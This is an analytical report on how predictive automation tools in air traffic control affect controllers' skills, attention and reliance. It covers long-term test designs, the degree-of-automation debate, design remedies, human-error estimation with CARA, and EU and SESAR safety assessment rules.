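There is little direct evidence on skill loss in controllers. In 1998 the National Research Council wrote that the size of the decline in controllers' skills was not well known, and in 2021 EASA still described research on complex skills in aviation as limited.

*Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) describes a small, direct test of skill loss in five Dutch military controllers, including a student and two instructors. Each controller handled busy approach traffic in a simulator. At the end of each run the landing system failed, and the controller had to guide an aircraft down by radar, which is rare in real work. The controllers could then take extra training. After two to four months without any training, they repeated the test. An instructor scored them out of ten.

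| Average score | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, complex traffic | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Planning | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Prioritisation | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Scanning | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Radio work | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Guiding an aircraft down by radar | 7.4 | 7.6 |

The overall average was 7.0 both times. The pattern fits the idea that planning fades before radio work, but an average drop of 0.4 among five people is only two points in total. In complex traffic, three controllers scored lower the second time, one scored the same and one rose from 5 to 7. The controller who improved had not handled such traffic for 18 months before the first test, and then took five training sessions. The first test came before the training, so the change in scores combines what people gained in training with what they lost afterwards.

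The recordings showed more than some of the scores did. One controller, whose score for complex traffic had fallen from 7 to 5, needed 31 radio calls to guide the aircraft down, compared with an average of 16. The instructor still gave that task a 7. Eye tracking also showed this controller scanning a smaller part of the display. The study examined time away from practice, so these results do not show the effect of a predictive tool.

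When air traffic collapsed in 2020, controllers lost practice on a much larger scale. By 30 March, Vienna airport was handling 30 movements instead of the usual 800, according to Vink. Many controllers came to believe that their skills had declined, but such beliefs are a poor measure of skill. EASA warns that people may overestimate what they can still do, and that experienced staff may be more prone to this.

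In *Maintenance of ATCO skills* (2021), EASA expected controllers who had long worked with merged sectors to forget the coordination procedures used when all sectors are open. It advised providers to plan for about 10% more traffic than forecast and to watch daily operations for signs of fading competence. IFATCA's *Safely Navigating the Industry Restart* warned that short-term increases in traffic could overload controllers while staffing was reduced. Neither document reports measurements of how controllers performed when traffic returned.

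The pandemic is also an imperfect comparison, because controllers lost practice in the whole job while traffic was light. A tool takes away practice in one part of the job while traffic stays heavy or grows. A sudden return of traffic is more like a tool failure, since in both cases controllers who are out of practice face a full sector.

Evidence on the effects of long-term automation use has to come from pilots. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which leaves an average of about 4,800 hours without one. The result is encouraging for well-learned hand-and-eye skills,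 but it can't show what happens to people who never had those hours, or to a controller's ability to project traffic.

### A test that lasts for years

The assessor should set a baseline before the tool arrives by having controllers handle busy simulated traffic with only their existing tools. The test should measure how many conflicts they miss, how early they act, how many instructions they need and how well those instructions fit together. If controllers need refresher training first, the baseline should come from a test taken after that training.

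They then repeat the test without the tool at set times, for example after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. The exercises should be equally difficult but use different traffic, and the people who score them should not know which controllers have been using the tool.

A comparison group is needed because scores can change for other reasons, such as a new route structure or growing familiarity with the simulator. Few providers will withhold a useful tool from half their staff for years, but many introduce one centre or group of sectors at a time. The controllers who are still waiting can serve as the comparison:

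**effect of the tool = change in the group with the tool − change in the group still waiting**

Suppose the group with the tool took an average of 60 seconds to find a conflict unaided before getting the tool, and 75 seconds a year later. Over the same year, the waiting group's average rose from 62 to 66 seconds. The tool's estimated effect is then a slowdown of 15 − 4 = 11 seconds. When the waiting group gets the tool, the assessor can check whether its times rise similarly.

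Each test also gives controllers practice, which can restore some of the skill being measured. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the retest. The assessor should therefore allow no warm-up and score the first run separately. With enough staff, it is better to test each controller at only one interval, some after 6 months, others after 12, and so on.

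A short simulation can't replace this. In the same pooled research, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations per month without use. At that rate, a week of simulation would produce a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations, and an assessor would need nearly 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. After a year, the loss would be close to one standard deviation, and about 18 people per group would be enough. If controllers lost skill half as fast because they still handle traffic every day, a year-long test would need about 70 per group.

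Besides the unaided runs, the assessor should include runs in which the tool suddenly fails. The controller starts with the tool working, at the traffic level the provider plans to allow with it, and the tool fails when traffic peaks. The assessor measures how long the controller takes to find and resolve the conflicts already developing, and compares this with the time available. Traffic managers can hold back later flights, but the controller must still handle the aircraft already in the sector.

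Comparing the two kinds of run helps to explain a poor result. A controller who does well when the tool is absent from the start but badly when it fails midway still has the skill. The controller lost track of the traffic or did not know the failure procedure, and more unaided practice alone may not fix that. The failure drill should include the supervisor and neighbouring controllers, since they have to reduce the flow of traffic and take over some of the coordination.

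### Regular practice without the tool

The usual remedy is to have controllers regularly work without the tool. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) states that controllers should always be able to manage their traffic safely if the tools fail, and calls for refresher training at least once a year. EASA's pandemic guidance suggests including simulator sessions with heavy traffic and less common operations in regular shifts.

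There is good evidence that people lose skills they don't use, so controllers have good reason to practise, but there is much less evidence on how often they need to. If Vink's ranking is roughly right, a yearly session may be enough for core skills but leaves too long a gap for rarely used failure procedures, which can fade within three to six months. Vink recommends "overlearning", or continuing to train after becoming competent, and gives the example of warship crews who practised fighting fires twice a week. EASA notes that overlearning can also make people complacent.

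The National Research Council describes an experiment in which people in a flight simulation took back an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes. They detected about 66% more malfunctions after the automation resumed, and the benefit lasted about 20 minutes. The experiment did not involve controllers, and it measured attention over minutes rather than skill over months. It supports short spells of manual work during a shift, but provides little evidence about whether a session every few months preserves the ability to project traffic.

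Practice also takes controllers away from live traffic. If a centre with 200 controllers gave each of them four two-hour sessions a year, the sessions would take 1,600 hours, or roughly the annual work of one controller, plus the time of instructors and simulator staff. IFATCA's *Simulator and Operational Duties* (2026) reviews the federation's policy that controllers should not handle live traffic after simulator duty in the same shift. If this meant that each session took up a whole eight-hour shift, the total would be 6,400 hours, or the annual work of about four controllers. Holding the sessions at the end of a shift would avoid much of this lost time, but controllers would then practise when tired.

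Switching the tool off in live traffic during quiet hours is cheaper. It maintains controllers' basic habit of searching, but it does not prepare them for a failure during peak traffic, and real flights lose the tool's protection while it is off. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) suggests that controllers could keep their skills by sharing the flights with software, but does not test this.

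A provider that can't give controllers enough practice can plan to reduce traffic after a failure. IFATCA recommends reducing traffic to match controllers' remaining skill if they have had no training to maintain it. This lowers capacity only while the tool is out, but traffic may not fall soon enough to help in the first few minutes. IFATCA also accepts that some skills may no longer be needed, so practice should concentrate on those that controllers need when the tool fails.

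The long-term test can also show how often controllers need to practise without the tool. If one group practises every three months and another once a year, the assessor can compare how well each group copes when the tool fails. A provider could then pay for the more frequent sessions only if they make a useful difference.

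## Changing the design when a test shows harm

Regular practice can limit skill loss, but some harms call for a change to the tool. The provider can change what the tool displays, when it displays it, or how much of the task it takes over. A change that reduces one harm can cause another, so the assessor needs to know which harm the tests found before recommending a change, and to test the new version afterward.

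### How much of the task the tool takes over

Researchers divide what a tool can automate into four stages. It can gather information, for example by dimming flights that seem irrelevant; analyse the information, for example by predicting that two aircraft will come too close; recommend a response, such as a heading; or carry out the response by sending the instruction to the aircraft. A tool has a higher degree of automation (DOA) if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage, for instance by recommending one heading instead of listing three.

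Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine work but to make people perform worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect ("the higher the trees are, the harder they fall"). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the claim on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from lowest to highest degree. They also ranked people's results, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order.

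| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent each pattern is, but not how large the effects are. Six of the experiments compared a tool that only analysed information with one that also recommended or took action. For that comparison, the figure was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing what to do. However, the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, because the other four have no result for performance after a failure.

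### The challenge from realistic control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, but the expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes earlier simulator studies with similar results. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to deal with failures. The researchers found 17 probable cases of operators losing track of events but concluded, after experts reviewed these cases, that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without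 affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning also point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants other than students. One of the four was Metzger and Parasuraman's test of en-route controllers, which scores zero on all six measures. A zero means only that results did not differ significantly between degrees of automation. It does not refute Metzger and Parasuraman's finding, in the same paper as the test, that controllers detected one conflict better with no aid than with an inaccurate one.

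Wickens and colleagues reply that the 2020 experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working and helped them deal with the failure. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews per condition may have been too few to show a difference, and the crews' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect.

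The objection about the valve matters most to someone assessing predictive tools, because the danger with these tools is that the tool itself gives no warning or a wrong one. The objection is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a refutation, but it adds no evidence that professionals suffer the effect, and the meta-analysis contains very little such evidence.

A test that could decide the question for air traffic control would need three groups of qualified controllers. One would work without the tool, one with a version that flags conflicts, and one with a version that also suggests a heading. After enough routine traffic to measure the benefit, the tool would fail without warning on the same conflict for both aided groups. Awareness questions would cover the aircraft's current levels and positions. If the lumberjack effect holds, the group with suggested headings will do best in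 routine traffic and worst when the tool fails. By the earlier calculation, the test would need about 60 controllers per group to detect even a large difference in misses.

The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues comes closest so far, although its participants were students. Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with a conflict their tool missed than students with a highlighting aid, but they did not overlook significantly more conflicts. Keeping people involved in the decision also had a drawback, because the students with the highlighting aid intervened more often when there was no conflict. The aid marked pairs of aircraft that would pass safely as well as those in conflict.

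Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that real systems combine functions in ways that do not fit on a single scale. For example, SafeOPS's go-around warning recommends nothing, so it seems to belong to the analysis stage. Yet *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) suggests placing it in EASA's category for decision support, one step above support for analysis. An assessor can use the stages to list what a controller no longer has to do, but not to predict how much harm will follow.

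### Which change for which harm

| Change | Harm it may reduce | Harm it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect events instead of predicting them | False alarms | Less warning time |
| Let the controller judge first | Over-reliance and skill loss | Later help, or none for conflicts the controller does not suspect |
| Explain predictions | Following wrong advice | Distraction and misplaced confidence |
| Match advice to the controller's style | Rejection of good advice | Acceptance of bad advice |
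| Show uncertainty | Too much trust in weak predictions | More to read and interpret |
| Hide weak predictions | False alarms | More misses by the tool |
| Give whole flights to software | Skill loss | Less awareness of those flights |

### Detecting go-arounds instead of predicting them

Beller and colleagues advise developers to consider a conventional solution before using machine learning. Some of the people they consulted would have been happy with a fast, reliable signal that a go-around had begun. In poor visibility, the controller may not notice the go-around on the radar before the pilots report it. Beller and colleagues expect a tool that detects go-arounds to be cheaper and easier to approve than one that predicts them.

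A detector could also cover the go-arounds that the SafeOPS tool fails to predict, about four in five. But its signal would come too late to hold the departing aircraft on the ground. In the Munich simulation, that aircraft was already in the air when the go-around began, so a detector could only have helped the controller turn one of the aircraft sooner. Controllers might also come to rely on a detector that almost never failed, so it would need its own test with an unannounced failure.

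### Letting the controller judge first

If tests show over-reliance or skill loss, one remedy is to have the controller look for conflicts before the tool gives its answer. The Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, has a tool called VERA that works this way. De Rooij and colleagues explain that a controller who suspects a conflict selects the two flights. VERA then extends their current tracks and shows when they will be closest, and how far apart and where they will be at that moment. The controller still has to allow for height and planned turns, because VERA's calculation includes neither.

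With VERA, controllers keep practising detection and have no alerts to wait for. But VERA cannot help with a conflict that the controller never suspects, and a distance that looks safe on the screen may be wrong if one of the aircraft is about to turn. Maastricht therefore also has an automatic alert for conflicts up to six minutes ahead. The description draws mainly on four hours of observing two controllers, so it doesn't show whether checking on request leads to fewer missed conflicts.

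A provider could also delay automatic alerts until the controller has had time to search. In the earlier illustration, controllers alone miss 1,000 of 100,000 conflicts. If the tool then flags 95% of those and the controllers act on every alert, only 50 remain. But controllers who know that the tool will check after them may search less carefully. If they overlooked 20% of conflicts, the tool would have to catch 20,000 and would miss 1,000 of them, as many as controllers miss without it.

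The delay also uses up warning time. An alert that normally comes 20 minutes ahead leaves enough time to wait a few minutes, but a go-around prediction that comes at most four minutes ahead does not.

### Explaining a prediction

An explanation of a prediction may help a controller recognise when it is wrong. SafeOPS used a method called SHAP, which calculates how much each input, such as the aircraft's speed or the wind, contributed to the prediction for one approach. Beller and colleagues suggest that this could show controllers in real time why the tool predicts a go-around, and let analysts check the prediction afterwards.

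The controllers Humm and Abate interviewed for SafeOPS wanted explanations to help them learn how the tool behaves, but had no time for them in live traffic. In the Munich simulation, an aircraft takes about 35 seconds to fly from four miles out to the point where the controller normally clears the departure for take-off, so ten seconds of reading would use more than a quarter of that time. Under EASA's guidance, as Beller and colleagues summarise it, developers decide when to give an explanation based on the urgency of the situation and the user's needs.

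One solution is to reserve detailed explanations for training and review. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display for replaying a simulated scenario. Controllers and instructors can move back and forth through the scenario to see how the software classified each conflict, which strategy it chose and how it changed the flight plans.

In live traffic, a simple mark on the display may be enough, like the marks that helped controllers find mistakes in the study by Procter and colleagues. When one of the programs also displayed its complete plans for every flight, a controller called it "a lot to interpret". Controllers did not always trust a decision they understood. They could still judge it to be poor controlling, which an explanation should allow. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were only watching.

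Explanations can't help when the tool misses a conflict, because there is no prediction to explain. If the tests found that controllers overlook these conflicts too, the provider needs a different remedy. An explanation can also make a false warning more convincing, so the assessor should include wrong predictions with plausible explanations in the next test.

### Matching the controller's own way of solving conflicts

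When a tool suggests solutions, controllers may reject safe ones because they would have solved the conflict differently. The European project MUFASA studied whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own style. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports the project's main experiment, with 16 experienced controllers. Each controller first solved the same conflict four times without being told that it was repeated. In a later simulation, each received advice that was presented as the computer's but was either a replay of their own solution or a colleague's different but safe one.

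Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. Even so, they disagreed with their own solutions in 25% of cases, perhaps partly because controllers are consistent only in broad terms. In a later analysis, Westin found that they tended to repeat choices such as whether to turn an aircraft in front of or behind another, but varied the direction and size of the turn.

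Westin also tested matching advice together with a more informative display in a simulation with nine trainees. They understood that display better and accepted matching advice slightly more often, but the display did not change the effect of matching. With the new display, they used speed changes more to solve conflicts, so advice based on solutions from the old display may no longer have matched their style. MAHALO, a later European project, applied the combination of matching and transparency to advice from machine learning.

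Higher acceptance does not necessarily improve safety. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 suggestions are unsafe, and that matching raises acceptance from 70% to 90% for good and unsafe suggestions alike. Controllers then accept 190 more good suggestions and 10 more unsafe ones. A controller who rejects a good suggestion usually only has to spend time finding another solution, whereas accepting an unsafe one can cause a loss of separation.

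The main experiment used only safe advice, so it can't show whether controllers would also accept unsafe advice in their own style. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how reliable they are, and suggests that matching may be most useful when a tool is new. A matched tool is also less useful as a second opinion, because it may repeat the controller's mistakes. Matching makes sense if tests show that controllers reject good advice, but it is the wrong remedy for over-reliance.

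### Showing uncertainty or hiding weak predictions

Showing how certain a prediction is reminds the controller that it may be wrong. But the controllers interviewed for SafeOPS did not want percentages, and Beller and colleagues say that people can have difficulty understanding a displayed probability, a limitation that developers should examine. The provider can instead raise the warning threshold to hide less certain predictions. This reduces false alarms but leaves more events without a warning.

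Two levels of warning are a possible compromise. In the earlier example with a lower threshold, the SafeOPS tool would correctly predict 180 go-arounds per 100,000 approaches and give 720 false alarms. If the tool showed its strong warnings (63 correct and 9 false) separately, 117 correct and 711 false warnings would remain at the weaker level. About one in seven weak warnings would be followed by a go-around, compared with one in 333 approaches overall.

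A weak warning would therefore be informative, but controllers would probably still hold the departure, as they told SafeOPS, and this would waste many slots. The weak warning is worth having only if it prompts a less disruptive response, such as planning a turn in advance. The assessor would have to test whether controllers limit themselves to that response in heavy traffic.

Designers can also discourage controllers from relying on the absence of a warning by never marking the other aircraft as expected to land.

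### Giving whole flights to software

Another way to preserve skills is to divide the traffic instead of the task. Software controls some flights completely, and the controller handles the others with the usual tools. This goes beyond a predictive tool, because the software gives instructions itself. Maastricht is developing such an arrangement for simple, routine flights. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) reports research with Maastricht controllers on how to choose these flights.

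In a first simulation, controllers could decide which flights to hand over to the software. They mostly ignored the suggested choices, and most rejected splitting the airspace between the software and the controller. In a later study, controllers rated the complexity of individual flights in real traffic pictures. They agreed well on the simplest and the most complex flights, so a provider may not need a separate scheme for each controller.

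The final simulation compared two ways of assigning flights, one based on how flights interact with one another and a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the interaction-based scheme, which was also slightly more efficient. These results support the concept's feasibility, but they don't show that controllers keep their skills.

The main new risk is a mixed conflict, between a flight handled by the controller and one handled by the software. If the software handles 4 of the 14 aircraft in a sector, then of the 91 possible pairs, 45 involve only the controller's flights, 6 involve only the software's, and 40 are mixed. Assigning flights that rarely come near others to the software should prevent many mixed conflicts. But controllers already pay little attention to flights without problems, so handing those over saves them little work.

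In the first simulation, controllers seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had handed over. De Rooij and colleagues point out that this makes mixed conflicts harder to detect and solve. If the software failed, the controller would also have to take back several unfamiliar flights at once. An assessor should therefore stage failures involving mixed pairs and measure how long controllers take to rebuild their mental picture of the traffic.

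### Testing the new version

The assessor should repeat the tests that found the harm and add a test for any new harm the change may cause. Any test with an unannounced failure needs new participants. Changing one feature at a time makes it easier to tell which change helped, but requires more controllers.

Trying many versions also makes it more likely that a poor one will pass by luck. If controllers overlook a failure 20% of the time, there is a 7% chance that none of 12 controllers will overlook it. If a provider tries five equally bad versions, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will be tested without any controller overlooking the failure. The provider can use small groups to choose between versions, but the assessor should keep a larger group of new controllers to test the final one.

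## Reaching a judgement and getting approval

Tests of the final version produce results in different units, such as percentages of missed events, seconds of delay and awareness scores. To reach one judgement, the assessor converts as many of these results as possible into the number of hazards that get past the controller. The authority that approves the tool then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

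### Adding up gains and harms

In the earlier illustration, controllers without the tool miss 1,000 of 100,000 conflicts. The tool warns of 95% of conflicts, and its false alarms lead to 9,500 unnecessary instructions. Suppose another 100 conflicts develop while the tool is out of service. The table gives a best and a pessimistic estimate for each way of missing a conflict.

| How controllers miss conflicts | Best estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
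|---|---|---|
| The tool is silent, and they miss 10% or 15% of 5,000 | 500 | 750 |
| They miss a conflict despite a warning | 95 | 95 |
| An unnecessary instruction causes a conflict they miss, in 1% or 3% of cases | 95 | 285 |
| The tool is out, and they miss 5% or 20% instead of 1% (extra misses) | 4 | 19 |
| Total | 694 | 1,149 |

The tool cuts missed conflicts by about 30% on the best estimate but increases them by about 15% on the pessimistic one. The assessor should report that the tool probably strengthens the barrier but that the tests have not shown this. The pessimistic values are unlikely to all be right at once, so the assessor could also repeatedly draw a random value from each range and report how often the total exceeds 1,000. The columns differ most in the first row, so further testing should start with conflicts that the tool misses.

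Outages hardly affect the total, so they need their own figures.

The assessor can't convert workload, trust and awareness scores into a number of missed conflicts, but can use them to help choose between the columns. If eye tracking shows that controllers look less often at unflagged aircraft, the pessimistic figure for silent events becomes more plausible.

### Estimating error rates with HEART and CARA

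When no test can supply an error rate, analysts often estimate it from published tables. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1986, gives a basic error rate for each general type of task and multiplies it for conditions that make errors more likely. Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA) applies the same method to air traffic control. Kirwan and Gibson (2007), in *CARA*, set out its technical basis, and Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, list its values and describe its use. The formula is:

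**error rate = basic rate × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …**

M is the largest multiplier for a condition, and A is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies, from 0.05 to 1.

Take a controller who has to identify a routine conflict in a busy sector. CARA's basic rate for this task is 0.01. Time pressure can multiply it by up to 11 and traffic complexity by up to 10. If the analyst sets A at 0.2 for time pressure and 0.1 for complexity, the result is:

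**0.01 × [(11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1] × [(10 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] = 0.01 × 3 × 1.9 = 0.057**

The controller would miss about 6% of such conflicts. A second analyst who doubled both values of A would get 14%, and no one could tell from the tables which analyst was right.

CARA is useful for comparing displays. Its basic error rate for responding to a visual change, such as a highlighted aircraft, is 13%. For a unique and trusted alarm that people both see and hear, the rate is 0.04%. A designer could use this comparison to question whether an orange label is enough for a go-around warning. The lower rate would not apply to a tool with many false alarms.

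The method is much weaker on over-reliance. CARA includes "trust in system" among its conditions but gives no multiplier for it. An analyst can therefore estimate how often a controller will overlook a warning, but not how much worse the controller performs when the tool gives no warning. Gibson and Kirwan also explain that CARA concentrates on general features of performance rather than errors of commission, which include following a tool's wrong advice.

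Gibson and Kirwan say they built CARA on HEART partly because researchers had run validation exercises on HEART. There is less evidence for CARA itself. They applied it in three safety cases and produced 27 estimates. For a landing guidance system, the CARA values were generally within a factor of ten of the HEART values. This shows that two related methods roughly agree, but not that either predicts real errors, and Gibson and Kirwan acknowledge that it was not a reliability study.

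Some of CARA's basic rates come from experiments and simulations, such as the 13% for a visual change, which has an uncertainty range of 5% to 30%. But the 1% for identifying a routine conflict is a "holding value" until better data are available. The multipliers come largely from older methods, some developed for the nuclear industry.

A tenfold error could change the outcome. In the table above, controllers would miss 50 of the conflicts that get no warning if their miss rate were 1%, but 500 if it were 10%. CARA can help an assessor find the tasks that matter most, but it can't settle a close result.

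### The break-even point for go-around warnings

For a go-around predictor, the assessor can turn the question round and ask how much worse controllers could become before the tool did harm. Suppose a warning cuts handling errors by a fraction b, and the tool's silence raises them by a fraction c. With these values in the miss-rate formula, the tool helps only if:

**c < b × recall / (1 − recall)**

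At four miles from the runway, the SafeOPS tool has a recall of 0.21. If warnings halve the errors, the limit for c is 0.5 × 0.21 / 0.79, or about 13%.

Suppose that controllers mishandle 10% of 300 go-arounds without the tool, or 30. The tool predicts 63 of the 300, and errors in those cases fall from 6.3 to about 3.2. If errors in the other 237 rise from 23.7 to about 26.9, the total is 30 again. An increase in the error rate from 10% to 11.3% in the unpredicted cases would therefore cancel the benefit.

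The limit depends heavily on recall:

| Distance from runway | Recall | Limit for c if warnings halve errors | Limit for c if warnings prevent all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 0.34 | 26% | 52% |
| 4 miles | 0.21 | 13% | 27% |
| 6 miles | 0.08 | 4% | 9% |

In the Munich simulation, a warning at two miles came too late to change anything, although the figures for that distance look the most favourable. If b is zero, the limit for c is also zero. A warning at six miles prevented the conflict, but the tool predicts so few go-arounds at that distance that a very small decline elsewhere would cancel the gain.

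These limits depend on several assumptions:

- **The go-arounds that the tool misses are no harder than the ones it predicts.** If controllers were already twice as likely to mishandle them, the four-mile limit would fall from 13% to under 7%.
- **False alarms cause no errors.** If controllers also mishandled 10% of the 9 false alarms that come with the 63 correct warnings, the limit would be about 9.5%.
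- **The measured recall is right.** It rests on 27 predicted go-arounds out of 129, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 15% and 29%. The limit would then be anywhere from 9% to 20%.
- **The traffic stays the same, and all errors are equally serious.** Closer spacing between landings, for example, could make every mishandled go-around more dangerous.

CARA gives a rough value for b. Its basic rate for failing to notice an unexpected change on the radar display is 30%, and 13% if the change is highlighted, which is 57% lower. That would put the four-mile limit at 15%. But the published ranges for the two rates overlap, and controllers also learn of go-arounds from pilots by radio, so these figures only weakly support the assumption that warnings halve the errors.

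Nobody has measured c. A test that counted errors would need about 8,500 controllers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 11.3%, so an assessor would have to rely on response times instead.

Abate and Humm name two conditions for accepting a predictive tool. Controllers must find its predictions mostly correct, and they must have training and clear guidelines on how to respond. A tool could meet both conditions and still weaken the controller as a safety barrier, because controllers judge its accuracy by the warnings they see, and most go-arounds happen without a warning. The minimum precision that Beller and colleagues propose would not prevent this, so the tool also needs a minimum recall, or a limit on how much worse controllers may perform when there is no warning.

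On the present evidence, an assessor could not say whether the SafeOPS tool would strengthen or weaken the barrier.

### The EU rules on changes

Regulation 2017/373 is the main EU law on changes to air traffic systems. A provider that plans a change must notify its authority, which decides whether to review the change. If it does, the provider needs the authority's approval before putting the change into service.

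The provider's safety assessment must cover people and procedures as well as equipment. It must identify the hazards, set and justify safety criteria, analyse the risks and specify how the provider will monitor the change. The provider must also give a complete, documented and valid argument that the change meets the criteria and will continue to meet them.

The regulation prescribes no test for over-reliance, changed attention or skill loss. If one of these could affect whether the change meets its criteria, the provider has to address it to make a sound argument. The provider chooses the evidence, and the authority judges whether it is enough. The choice of criteria is therefore important. A criterion such as "controllers handle unpredicted go-arounds as well as they do now" would require evidence about those cases, while one about the tool's accuracy would not.

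A separate law, Regulation 2015/340, covers controllers' licences. It requires refresher training that includes abnormal and emergency situations, which gives controllers some practice for a tool failure, but providers don't have to measure whether a particular tool has eroded a skill.

### How SESAR projects assess safety and human performance

SESAR projects prepare much of the evidence that providers later use. Their safety method uses a "success approach" to assess how far a new system reduces existing risks when it works, and a "failure approach" to assess the risks it creates when it fails.

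A separate assessment covers human performance. According to the *Final Project Report*, the team first works to understand the concept and then its implications for the people involved. It then improves and validates the concept, and finally decides whether the project is ready for the next phase. At each stage the team backs its arguments with evidence, which has to become more detailed as the project matures. But whether a project tests for over-reliance depends on whether the team identifies it as an issue and how it chooses to investigate it.

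### What one safety file contains

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ10-02a* (2019) is the safety assessment of tools that detect conflicts, help controllers resolve them and monitor whether aircraft follow their expected paths. The project ran seven exercises, most of which gave existing tools better data from the aircraft. The team described the assessment as a specimen, and a provider would still need one for its own airspace.

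For the success approach, the team took an Accident-Incident Model diagram for en-route mid-air collisions and marked the failures that better tools should make less frequent, such as "failed to detect conflict". These criteria give the direction of each change but not its size.

For the failure approach, the team listed 11 hazards, each with possible protections and a maximum frequency. One hazard is that the tactical controller's tool "misleads the controller into missing a tactical conflict". The model tolerates 0.0001 events of this severity per flight hour. The team divided that by 25, the number of hazards assumed to share the allowance, and by a further factor of 2, which the method uses to allow for details such as how many aircraft are exposed:

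**0.0001 / (25 × 2) = 0.000002 per flight hour**

To show with 95% confidence that the tool meets a target of at most one event in 500,000 flight hours, a test would need about 1.5 million flight hours without an event. A controller handling 14 aircraft at a time would need more than 100,000 hours to accumulate that many. The provider can therefore only argue in advance, rather than show by testing, that the tool will meet such a target.

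The file sets the same limit for nuisance alerts. Taken literally, that would allow one nuisance alert in 500,000 flight hours, which is hard to reconcile with the frequent false alarms of the tools described earlier. The hazard table refers to nuisance alerts that increase workload, "potentially leading to a missed tactical conflict". The team may have meant to limit those missed conflicts, but the objective as worded covers every nuisance alert. An authority would need to know which of the two the provider had promised to limit.

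#### The assumption about manual checking

The first protection listed against a misleading tool is that the controller "picks up encounter from radar scan". The team could expect this because it had assumed that both the planning and the tactical controller detect conflicts "manually" in parallel with the tool. In the assumptions log, the validation column is blank for these two assumptions, while many others are marked as needing validation or have a reference to a section of the file.

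The assumption carries a lot of weight. Suppose tactical conflicts occur 0.01 times per flight hour, the most the model tolerates for conflicts left over from planning, and the tool misses 5% of them. If controllers miss 1% of those, CARA's basic rate for a routine conflict, the hazard occurs at this rate:

**0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per flight hour**

That is already two and a half times the limit. If controllers who are used to the tool miss 10%, the rate is 25 times the limit. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a provider can't demonstrate that it meets the target without knowing how well controllers detect conflicts the tool misses.

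The second protection listed is other tools, including short-term conflict alert. EUROCONTROL's 2010 policy allows a safety net as one of several protections, but if controllers stop scanning, the net and any remaining tools have to detect more of the conflicts.

Several entries mention harms discussed here. The file includes the risk that false alarms about deviating aircraft will lead to a "loss of trust", so that a controller neglects a real deviation. It also requires training to remind controllers that the improved monitoring tool may not warn them when an aircraft deviates. This is sensible, but research on over-reliance gives little reason to expect a reminder to be enough.

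If the tactical tool is found to have failed, the planned response is to work without it and reduce the flow of traffic. The file also includes a proposal to switch off medium-term conflict detection in bad weather if necessary, because aircraft avoiding storms no longer follow their planned routes. In both cases, controllers need their unaided skills at a difficult moment, but neither entry includes a check that they still have those skills.

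#### A change that gives silence a new meaning

One exercise shows how a technical improvement can affect the controller's task. The French provider DSNA wanted fewer false alarms from medium-term conflict detection. The existing software calculated every planned climb as if it would start as soon as the aircraft entered the sector, so it warned of traffic at every level along the way. The new version checks only the aircraft's entry and exit levels for the sector. It ignores those in between because the controller has not yet cleared the climb.

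The lack of a warning therefore no longer means the climb is free of conflicts. Before clearing an aircraft towards its exit level, the tactical controller should look for conflicts and then confirm the result with the "what-if" function. The team made this confirmation a safety requirement.

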